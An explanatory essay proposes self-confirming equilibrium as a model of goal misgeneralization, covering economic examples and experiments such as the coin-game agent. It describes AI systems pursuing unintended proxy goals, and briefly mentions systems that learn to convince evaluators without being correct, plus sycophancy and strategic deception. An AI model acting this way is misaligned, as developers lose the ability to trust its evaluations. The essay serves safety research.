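# Self-confirming equilibria as a model of goal misgeneralization

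## What are the two ideas, and why connect them?

Self-confirming equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. It describes a stable state in which a learner makes the best choices it can given its beliefs and never sees evidence against them, even though some are false. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

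A diner who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back can form a lasting false belief. If the kitchen was only having an off night, the diner now underrates the restaurant, and only another meal there could correct the mistake. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a chapter on how people learn from experiences they select, opens with this habit and points out that underrating a restaurant tends to last longer than overrating it, because people who overrate it go back and discover their mistake.

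Some made-up numbers show how one bad meal can keep a diner away for good. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more probable the new evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose the restaurant is either good, serving a bad meal one time in ten, or poor, serving one six times in ten, and the diner starts with even odds. The diner then expects a good meal there 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent at the usual place, and so tries the restaurant. If the meal is bad, the odds become six to one that the restaurant is poor, because a bad meal is six times as probable at a poor restaurant. The expected rate of good meals drops to about 47 percent, so the diner goes back to the usual place. Meals there never change the odds, since they are just as probable whether the other restaurant is good or poor.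 If the restaurant is in fact good, the diner never finds out, although two good meals in a row there would have been enough to reverse the choice.

The diner need not be stupid to end up in this position. Denrell (2024) analyzes a milder case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, where a bad first impression leads the learner to sample less but not to stop. The learner draws two payoffs from a source whose true average is zero, then ten more if the first two average above zero and only one more if they do not. The final average is negative about 59 percent of the time. Even careful Bayesian learners, whose estimates are right on average, usually estimate too low. This bias fades as samples accumulate, but the diner has stopped sampling and so is worse off.

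Whether people get stuck like this depends on the setting. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a rigged start meant to make one bag look better. When the draws could only win money or win nothing, participants showed no lasting bias. When they were trying to avoid something unpleasant, they kept favoring one bag and also misjudged the odds when asked. People sometimes escape the trap, presumably because they try the other bag often enough.

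### Stable states with and without true beliefs

In game theory, a best reply to a belief is the choice that does best given that belief. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best reply to their beliefs about the other players, and all these beliefs are correct. For example, drivers may keep to the right because they expect everyone else to do so. Their expectation is correct, and no driver gains by switching sides alone.

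In a self-confirming equilibrium, as in a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a best reply given his beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only about what actually happens when everyone plays as they do. They may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, point out that if such an equilibrium occurs repeatedly, no player ever observes play that contradicts his beliefs. Every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, because what players observe never contradicts a true belief. Some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria, and how much the two concepts differ depends on feedback, meaning what a player observes after acting. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, notes that less informative feedback allows more wrong beliefs to survive. Formenti also finds the same idea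 in the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who remarked in 1937 that an equilibrium may exist only because some people have no chance to learn the facts that would change their plans.

A self-confirming equilibrium does not require opponents. In the diner's case, neither restaurant is a player in the game, but the diner's state is still self-confirming because eating at the usual place is the best reply to the diner's belief, and that belief correctly predicts every meal the diner eats.

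### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A training process then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The training distribution is the set of situations the agent meets during training, together with how often it meets each. A situation of a kind that training never included is outside this distribution. The policy still produces an action there, but no reward has shaped that action.

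Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in the training levels it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before. The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the behavioral goal, the one the agent appeared to pursue, was to reach the end of the level. Throughout training, both goals had required the same moves.

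This failure is different from one caused by a badly written reward. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term goal misspecification for cases where the goal given to a system is an imperfect stand-in for the one people had in mind. In the report's example, an experiment found that feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but not better at producing correct ones. The feedback in that experiment was flawed, whereas the reward in the coin game was correct, since the coin was the only thing rewarded.

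Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which was trained to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated world and could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its ability to navigate and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered well through the obstacles, but it followed the bot and collected so many penalties that it scored worse than an agent doing nothing would have. The paper uses the term goal misgeneralization only for the second kind of failure, and only when the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

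Goal misgeneralization is a practical worry because ordinary checks can miss it. An agent with this problem can perform well in training and evaluation but still behave unexpectedly once deployed (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the evaluation levels also have the coin at the end, we can't tell from a perfect score which goal the agent has learned.

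### The proposed link

In both cases, the behavior is stable because it never produces the evidence that would change it. The diner never eats the meal that would correct their opinion of the restaurant, and the coin agent never trains on a level where the coin is somewhere other than the end. Suppose the agent acts as if it believed that reward lies at the end of the level. That belief correctly predicts every reward the agent collects in training, and running to the end is the best reply to it. More training on the same kind of level therefore gives the agent no reason to abandon the belief. The belief is false only about levels left out of training, just as the diner's belief is false only about meals the diner doesn't eat.

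Parts of this are already familiar in machine learning under other names. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) observes that a proxy goal may encourage much the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior in deployment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example outside video games. A system trained to answer questions, using only correct labels, may learn to give either correct answers or the answers a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training distribution, so training does not determine which one the system learns.

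The economics could help explain how long such an error lasts and what ends it. Fudenberg and Levine ask how much play off the usual path is needed before any long-run outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and how much of it learners will actually do. Both questions also apply to training. If the link holds, a developer who finds an agent running past coins should not expect more training on levels of the same kind to help, and should ask where the missing experience could come from.

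### Three reasons for doubt

The likeness might be superficial, first because it is unclear whose belief is at issue. The diner chooses, holds the belief and revises it. Reinforcement learning divides these jobs. The policy picks the actions, the training process revises the parameters, and the developers choose the levels and form their own opinion of what the agent has learned. The word "learner", meaning whatever chooses actions and revises its beliefs or parameters from the results, could refer to more than one of these, and the choice changes what counts as evidence. The sphere agent, for example, could observe its penalties, so it did receive contrary evidence after deployment, but it kept following the bot. An equilibrium that depends on missing evidence does not describe this behavior very well. A better explanation is that training had finished, so the agent's parameters no longer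 changed. Or perhaps the diner's real counterpart is the developer, who sees high scores on familiar levels, concludes that the agent is pursuing coins, and has not yet looked at a level that could show otherwise.

It is also unclear whether exploring, which means taking an action for what it may teach rather than for its expected reward, would have helped. The diner could have tested the mistaken belief by going back to the restaurant on any evening, but chose not to. The coin agent could not have tested its error in training, because every training level had the coin at the end and no route would have led to one elsewhere. This difference is serious because the classic remedy for a self-confirming equilibrium is for the learner to experiment more.

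Another case from Shah and colleagues fits neither description. They trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection, in episodes so short that monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Yet it had received the information needed to tell the two goals apart during training, when it was rewarded for eating some apples and never for picking up a shield. The explanation that the evidence never arrives therefore looks too simple here. A policy that overvalued shields scored well enough in training that the error persisted despite some evidence against it.

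The most serious doubt is whether the agent's error is a belief at all. Self-confirming equilibrium takes what the learner wants as given and places the mistake in its beliefs. The diner, for example, always wants good food. Langosco and colleagues separate an agent's capabilities from its goals, and say the two roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding the reward function. The coin agent might then have a mistaken estimate of where reward lies, which is close enough to a false belief. But training might instead have produced an agent that pursues the end of the level for its own sake. That agent could know the coin is somewhere else and still run past it, without making any factual mistake. Or the agent may have neither a false belief nor such a goal, just a habit of moving right. The definition that Shah and colleagues use deliberately leaves these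 possibilities open, since it requires only that the behavior be consistent with some unintended goal, not that the agent have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. The difference matters for the remedy. Showing the agent where the coin is might correct a false belief, whereas an unwanted goal would call for further training to change it.

### Where the idea stands

The nearest published work is *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, February 2026), which applies a relative of self-confirming equilibrium to three failures of language models: sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), hallucination (confidently producing falsehoods) and strategic deception. It describes a model as trapped in a "self-confirming equilibrium", where unsafe actions generate biased data that reinforces a flawed picture of the world. But its formal tool is Berk-Nash rationalizability,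 which economists developed for learners who have no true model of the world among those they can consider. The diner is not in that position, because the diner's hypotheses included the true one, "the restaurant is good", which the diner dropped after one meal. The coin agent may not be in it either, if its network could have represented "reward lies at the coin" just as well as "reward lies at the end".

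As of early December 2026, no paper appears to apply self-confirming equilibrium itself to goal misgeneralization. The definitions of both ideas come from published work, but the argument that they correspond is new, and no published result yet supports it as a whole.

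## How can a false belief survive unlimited experience?

A learner who keeps repeating one action sees only the results of that action, as a diner who always eats at the same restaurant learns only about that restaurant. Several different beliefs about the world may predict those results equally well. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to define self-confirming policies for a single decision maker. The decision maker, such as a bettor, a firm or a central bank, both chooses the actions and revises the beliefs.

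### One learner, two conditions

The learner faces the same decision repeatedly. Each time, she picks an action $a$ from a set $A$, and chance determines the state $s$, which stands for everything relevant that she does not control. A model $\sigma$ gives a probability to each state. The true model, $\sigma^*$, never changes, and her actions do not affect it. She does not know which model is true, but the set of models she considers, $\Sigma$, includes it.

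After acting, she observes a message $m = f(a, s)$, where $f$ is the feedback function. She can always work out her payoff from the message, but she may not be able to work out the state, and how much she learns about it may depend on her action.

Her belief, $\mu$, spreads probability over the models in $\Sigma$. If $R(a, \sigma)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ when model $\sigma$ is true, the payoff she expects from $a$ is

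$$V(a, \mu) = \sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \mu(\sigma)\, R(a, \sigma),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if there is a continuum of models.

Now suppose she takes the same action $a^*$ forever. In the long run, she learns how often each message follows it. Write $\hat f_a(\sigma)$ for the message frequencies that model $\sigma$ predicts for action $a$. Her evidence cannot separate the true model from any other model that predicts the same frequencies for $a^*$. These models form the set

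$$\hat\Sigma_{a^*}(\sigma^*) = \{\sigma \in \Sigma : \hat f_{a^*}(\sigma) = \hat f_{a^*}(\sigma^*)\}.$$

An action $a^*$ and a belief $\mu^*$ are a self-confirming equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

$$\mu^*\big(\hat\Sigma_{a^*}(\sigma^*)\big) = 1 \qquad \text{(confirmed belief)}$$

$$V(a^*, \mu^*) \ge V(a, \mu^*) \ \text{ for every } a \in A \qquad \text{(subjective best reply)}$$

The confirmed-belief condition requires the agent to put all her probability on models that correctly predict the long-run results of the action she actually takes, $a^*$. The best-reply condition requires that, given this belief, no other action looks better to her. Only the messages that $a^*$ produces constrain her belief, so she can be wrong about every other action. She may even give the true model a probability of zero.

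More experience does not correct a false belief that is confirmed, just as meals at the usual place never changed the diner's odds. All the models she still considers give any particular message the same probability, so Bayesian updating leaves her belief unchanged. Battigalli and colleagues also prove a converse. If she gives some probability to models that fit her long-run evidence, and no message she expects could change her belief, then her belief is confirmed.

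A learner can end up in such a state without starting there. Battigalli and colleagues adapt a 1988 result by the economists David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer to show that a Bayesian learner's actions and beliefs settle, with probability one, on a self-confirming equilibrium. The result requires some technical conditions, including that actions vary continuously and that each belief has a single best action. Which equilibrium she reaches can depend on chance, since early results affect what she tries later.

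### The bettor who stays on green

Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the definition with an urn of 90 balls, each black, green or yellow. In each round, a bettor names a color, someone draws a ball, and she receives one euro if the color matches. She learns only whether she won, so she knows the ball's color after a win, but after a loss it could be either of the other two.

The urn holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls. Black wins half the time, so it is the best bet. Suppose she keeps betting on green. She wins about 39 percent of the time, which is better than the one in three she would expect from an urn with equal numbers of each color. In the long run, she becomes certain, correctly, that the urn holds 35 green balls. But she can never learn from betting on green how the other 55 balls divide between black and yellow.

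Battigalli and colleagues note that she stays on green if she finds it likely enough that green is the most common color. Their numbers imply that betting on green is a best reply whenever she expects between 20 and 35 of those 55 balls to be black. If she expects more than 35, black looks better than green, and if she expects fewer than 20, yellow does.

| What she believes about the other 55 balls | Black balls expected | Yellow balls expected | Best bet |
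|---|---|---|---|
| She has no idea how they divide | 27.5 | 27.5 | Green |
| 60% chance of 45 black and 10 yellow, 40% chance of the reverse | 31 | 24 | Green |
| 80% chance of 45 black and 10 yellow, 20% chance of the reverse | 38 | 17 | Black |
| 90% chance of 10 black and 45 yellow, 10% chance of the reverse | 13.5 | 41.5 | Yellow |

Plain ignorance is enough to keep her on green, and so is a belief that gives the true urn a 60 percent chance. But under the definition, she compares only the payoffs she expects from the next bet. A patient bettor with the 60 percent belief might try black to learn from the result.

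A belief like the third breaks the equilibrium, because she then bets on black and can discover how often it wins. But she has a 1 in 32 chance of losing her first five bets on black, and Battigalli and colleagues point out that enough bad luck can send her back to green for good. The fourth belief leads her to bet on yellow. She could work out the number of black balls by subtraction if she stayed on yellow long enough to learn that there are only 10 yellow ones. But if she always takes the bet that looks best, she returns to green as soon as her losses bring the expected number of yellow balls below 35, when she still expects fewer black balls than green ones.

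*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) shows that the set of self-confirming equilibria also grows as people become more averse to ambiguity (unknown odds). An ambiguity-averse bettor who expects 38 black balls but isn't sure might still prefer green, whose odds she knows.

She cannot get stuck on every bad bet. If she always bets on yellow, she learns that 10 balls are yellow, which leaves 80 that are black or green. Whatever split she believes in, she must expect at least 40 of one of those colors, so yellow cannot be a best reply to any confirmed belief. She can get stuck on green only because green wins fairly often.

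Either of two changes to the setup would remove the problem, even if she kept betting the same way. First, if someone showed her each ball after the draw, she would learn the whole composition of the urn whatever she bet on. Battigalli and colleagues prove more generally that when what the learner finds out about the state does not depend on her action, every self-confirming action is truly the best one. Second, if she knew from the start that the urn held 10 yellow balls, betting on green would be enough to reveal the number of black ones. A false belief can therefore survive only if her own behavior leaves a gap in the evidence and she lacks the outside knowledge to fill it.

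### Several players

The idea began in game theory, where a player's uncertainty includes how other people would react. Pierpaolo Battigalli called it "conjectural equilibrium" in a 1987 thesis, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used "subjective equilibrium" for a similar concept in the 1990s. The current name, "self-confirming equilibrium", comes from Levine and Fudenberg, whose 1993 definition covers games in which players move in turn. When all the players follow their strategies, the resulting sequence of moves is called the path of play. The 1993 definition requires each player's beliefs about the others to be correct at every decision point on this path. Beliefs about points that play never reaches can be wrong, whereas Nash equilibrium requires those to be correct too.

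Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, list four ways this freedom can lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium produces. Two players may disagree about what a third would do in a situation that never arises. A player may think that several opponents' untested reactions are correlated when the opponents in fact choose independently. If many people take turns in the same role, they may hold different beliefs, some of them false. Players may also be wrong about the probabilities of chance events when they have to learn them from experience. The urn and the diner's restaurant are both examples of the fourth.

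The two concepts coincide when these sources of error are absent. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, gives the simplest case, in which all players move at the same time, so there are no unreached decision points to be wrong about. This assumes that players see afterwards what everyone did. The urn bettor also chooses without seeing the ball, but she can stay wrong because she learns only whether she won. In two-player games, every self-confirming outcome is a Nash outcome if beliefs about chance are correct and each player holds a single belief.

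With more players, the conditions are harder to state. Levine and Fudenberg claimed in the original paper that a property they called consistency, together with other conditions on beliefs, always gives a Nash outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample and proves the result under a stricter condition. The original conclusion still holds for games with "observed deviators", in which players can tell who departed from the expected play.

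### Policies in use and policies never tried

Some false beliefs last longer than others. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) distinguish those that lead someone to adopt a bad policy from those that lead someone to avoid a good one. Their example of the first kind is based on the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in data gathered under one policy may disappear when the policy changes.

In the example, a peasant can eat some seed corn, which is worth one unit to him, or plant it and harvest four. The ruler takes one unit in peacetime and all four in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. The peasant plants because he keeps 1.5 units on average, which is more than he gets from eating the corn. An adviser then notices that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes only one, and recommends high taxes all the time. When the ruler follows this advice, the peasant eats the seed, revenue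 falls to zero, and the ruler learns that the advice was bad.

The opposite mistake may never come to light. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate it with a simplified version of a model of inflation by Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha. A policy maker chooses high or low inflation, and consumers then respond in a way that produces high or low unemployment. Low unemployment is worth 2 to the policy maker and low inflation is worth 1. Consumers in fact choose low unemployment either way, so low inflation would give the policy maker 3. But the policy maker believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment and give only 1. High inflation brings low unemployment and a payoff of 2, exactly as expected, and so the policy maker keeps choosing it. (The paper prints this payoff as 1, but the values it assigns add up to 2.)

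This outcome is also a Nash outcome, but in the Nash version consumers really would respond to low inflation with high unemployment, so the policy maker is right to avoid low inflation. Fudenberg and Levine ask why consumers would respond this way, since it goes against their own interests. The self-confirming version requires only that the policy maker wrongly believes they would. A policy maker who knew what consumers wanted could discover the mistake by reasoning alone. *Payoff information and self-confirming equilibrium* develops a stricter version of the concept, in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to judge how those opponents would react.

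The simplified model doesn't explain why anyone would believe in the trade-off. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online lecture based on a 1999 book by Sargent, gives a fuller account with numbers. Suppose that unemployment averages 5 percent whatever inflation the government plans, because the public comes to expect the planned rate. Only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, and each point of it lowers unemployment by one point. The government does not control inflation perfectly, so surprises happen and create a real downward slope in its data. When it plans 5 percent inflation and fits a line to the results, it finds that unemployment equals 10 minus inflation.

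The government wants to minimize the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation. According to its line, the best choice is 5 percent inflation with 5 percent unemployment, for a total of 50, and this is what it gets on average. The line also implies that zero inflation would mean 10 percent unemployment, for a total of 100. In fact, unemployment would stay at 5 percent and the total would be 25. The line has the right slope for surprise inflation, but the government mistakenly applies it to planned inflation, which it never changes. The outcome is worse if the government fits a line that predicts inflation from unemployment rather than unemployment from inflation, because the trade-off then looks even more attractive and inflation settles at 10 percent.

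Accidental variation therefore does not always expose an error, and here it seems to support one. Fudenberg and Levine give another case, in which an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor. When both do, the combined gain to country and investor is 3 per country. Occasionally one country refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and the country that refused gets nothing. The agency concludes that monopolies are essential. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest in each, and the gain would be 4 per country. The agency would discover this only if both refused at the same time.

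In other settings, small variations are enough to correct a false belief. In the 1970s, Frank Hahn proposed that firms might keep their prices fixed because they wrongly expect any change to reduce profits. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that such a belief could last. Real prices shift a little all the time with inflation and rivals' prices, and firms see how their profits respond, so they would at least find the best price near the current one.

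The historical evidence for the inflation story is mixed. Fudenberg and Levine report that Sargent, Williams and Zha argue that a self-confirming equilibrium by itself explains neither the acceleration of American inflation in the 1970s nor its steep fall in the 1980s. In their model, the government starts with a mistaken belief and corrects it as data accumulate, which they say accounts for many details of the period.

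Laboratory games suggest that untested beliefs can be costly, at least over short periods. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Fudenberg and Levine find that responders knowingly give up some money by refusing offers, but proposers lose three to five times as much because they do not know which other offers would be accepted. But participants usually play only about ten rounds, too few to learn how often people refuse each possible offer, so these losses do not show that the errors would survive long experience.

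### Why the more revealing policy does better

A learner may have several self-confirming policies, some worse than others. Battigalli and colleagues prove that if one of them reveals more about the true model than another, it also gives a payoff at least as high. In symbols, if $a$ and $b$ are both self-confirming and

$$\hat\Sigma_a(\sigma^*) \subseteq \hat\Sigma_b(\sigma^*), \quad \text{then} \quad R(a, \sigma^*) \ge R(b, \sigma^*).$$

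The condition on the left means that long experience with $a$ rules out every model that long experience with $b$ would rule out, and possibly more.

A learner who has settled on $a$ considers only models that fit her evidence. By assumption, all of these models also correctly predict the results of $b$, including its payoff. She therefore knows what both $a$ and $b$ earn. Since she still chooses $a$, it must earn at least as much as $b$.

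Their example is a firm that knows its costs but not how much customers will pay. Suppose each unit costs 4 to make, and the price is 10 minus the quantity sold, plus random noise. The best output is 3 units, for an average profit of 9. If the firm believes that the price starts below 4 instead of at 10, it expects to lose money on any sale, so it produces nothing and never sees a price. Producing nothing is self-confirming because the firm gets no evidence against its belief, even though it misses out on an average profit of 9. Producing 3 units is also self-confirming, since the prices the firm receives reveal the true level of demand. If a contract forced the firm to produce even a small amount, it would learn the truth from those prices, and only the best output would remain self-confirming.

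The theorem does not rank every pair of policies. Betting on black reveals the number of black balls and betting on green reveals the number of green ones. Neither bet reveals everything the other does, so the theorem does not rank them, even though black pays more. The theorem also compares only policies that are already self-confirming. A learner who picks an action purely for its information may do badly, as the urn bettor would if she stayed on yellow after learning the number of yellow balls. With several players, the ranking holds only if everyone else's strategy stays the same, because otherwise a player could learn more and still earn less as the others changed their strategies.

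## What have the experiments on goal misgeneralization shown?

The urn bettor's mistake is easy to describe because her possible beliefs are the possible contents of the urn. There is no comparable list of possible beliefs for a neural network, so researchers define goal misgeneralization by what a trained system does. In nearly all the experiments below, the learner is the training process, which revises the parameters, and the agent has stopped learning by the time researchers test it.

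### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues set two requirements. Outside its training distribution, the policy must earn little reward, and its behavior must be easier to explain as the pursuit of a goal than as a fixed routine. For the second requirement they use a test that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test compares two explanations of a path $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces. An "agent" acts so as to collect some reward $R$. A "device" $d$ responds to each observation in a set way, whatever comes of it. The path's probability under each explanation is

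$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where each $\eta$ is a prior weight, showing how plausible a reward function or device was before anyone saw the path. A policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths in the new environment.

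Langosco and colleagues tried the test on paths they generated themselves on a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths took the shortest route to the square where the goal had been before it moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced these. Other paths wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route, and for these the probability was only 0.07. So the test can distinguish a misdirected policy from an incompetent one, at least on a small grid with scripted paths. In larger environments the sums quickly become impossible to compute, so for their video games the researchers instead proposed a goal that would explain what the agent did.

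The definition from Shah and colleagues covers any learning system and does not mention reward. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. A system counts as capable if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional.

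The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose the coin sat on a ledge higher than the agent could jump, and the agent ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent would earn nothing while clearly pursuing some goal. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, since no quick adjustment would get the agent onto the ledge. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also requires that the agent stay capable in the new situations. The stricter definition is closer to the economic model, since the urn bettor could have named black in any round and only her belief kept her from doing so.

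### What has to be true for it to happen

Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves that are useless elsewhere, and then it fails without pursuing any goal. Second, there must be a proxy, a different goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. The proxy is necessary because the agent scored well in training, so whatever it pursues must have been correlated with reward there.

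Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure, since training on the same levels could also have produced an agent that chases coins. Almost every realistic task meets both. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one solution when the data allow several. They expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or can be achieved more often.

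An example from Shah and colleagues, which involves no neural network, shows that the same data can fit different preferences. An assistant learns to book flights by searching for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain a customer's past choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both of her recorded choices, she took the only nonstop flight. Those choices match her true preferences, but weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain them just as well. An assistant that happens to find these weights first will book her expensive flights at night, even though it made no mistake in fitting the data.

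### The coin at the end of the level

The coin agent trained on 100,000 levels, which a program generated to differ from one another, and the coin was worth 10 points in each. Langosco and colleagues chose the game from a family called Procgen because its designers built it to force agents to learn general skills. The obstacles and enemies varied between levels but the position of the coin did not, so the variety gave the agent no information about which goal the reward was for.

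The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some fraction of the levels. Random placement in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger fractions reduced it further. Running to the end still earned the reward in the other 98 percent. This is good evidence that missing experience was the cause, because the same network, trained the same way, learned to pursue coins once a few levels required it.

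Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten training runs, and got the same failure. When they let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent later found coins in every part of the level. They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. Its score hardly changed, so it had probably been collecting coins only by bumping into them. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to coins would have, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

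"Move right", "reach the end" and "touch the wall" all describe what the agent did in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their system: the actor, which picks the moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Across 950 images from the game, these estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

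So the actor and the critic learned different proxies from the same rewards. This complicates the idea that the agent plays a best reply to a false belief. The critic's estimate is the closest thing the agent has to a belief about where the reward is, and an agent acting on that estimate would have stopped at the wall. To describe running right as a best reply, we have to attribute some other belief to the agent.

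### Proxies that are only roughly right

In another game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But unless the region was quite large, agents still used location as a guide, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

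That result does not fit the definition of a confirmed belief, which has to predict the learner's long-run experience exactly. The belief that the cheese is in the corner stopped predicting it exactly as soon as the cheese began to move. Perhaps the proxy lasted because the agent lost so little by following it. An agent that heads for the corner and then looks around will usually be close to the cheese. In the coin game, Shah and colleagues needed only a modest spread of positions to get rid of the proxy, so the amount of contrary experience needed seems to vary between setups.

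Position was the misleading cue in both games. To remove it, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the path to the gem crossed the line). The agent misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow objects. The training reward was correct for either goal.

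In their last game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, earning reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests. This resembles a person who first wants money for what it can buy and later saves it for its own sake.

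### Agents that leave their training behind

In these experiments, researchers changed the environment between training and test. Shah and colleagues also built cases in which the agent's own success changes the environment.

One experiment placed a shield-gathering agent on a 14-by-14 grid that started with five apples, five monsters and five shields. The agent earned one point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, unless it had a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappeared. Training episodes ended after 25 steps, usually with monsters still on the grid. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

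The agent did not ignore apples altogether. Its behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals between these two that would have done well in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

In a second case, the agent never stops learning, so the learner is the agent together with its training process. The agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down on a 10-by-10 grid. New trees grow faster when more are standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees left, 9 percent with one and one in a million with none. The best policy is to cut slowly when trees are scarce.

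At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut anything, so any improvement in its cutting brought more reward. This experience was equally consistent with "cut sustainably" and "cut as fast as possible". As the agent got better, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave around six to nine trees standing. Here the mistake produced the evidence that corrected it, which never happens in a self-confirming equilibrium. But the correction depended on that one-in-a-million chance of regrowth. When Shah and colleagues set the chance to zero, the agent again destroyed all the trees, and they never grew back.

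The sphere agent, which followed a partner into penalty after penalty, is a more natural example because its builders were studying how agents learn from others and had not designed it to fail. In training, its partner might vanish partway through, so the agent had to follow the partner and remember the order of the spheres. Following earned no reward in itself, but it was an excellent proxy for visiting the spheres in the right order because the partner was always right. With the misleading bot, the agent did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Presumably it had never learned to treat penalties as a reason to abandon a partner, because no partner in training had led it to one.

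The last case involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of simple sums containing letters. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked the user for the value of 6 before answering 8. The examples fitted both the prompt's instruction to give the result once all the values were known and the rule "ask at least one question first". Gopher's parameters did not change, so the ten examples took the place of training.

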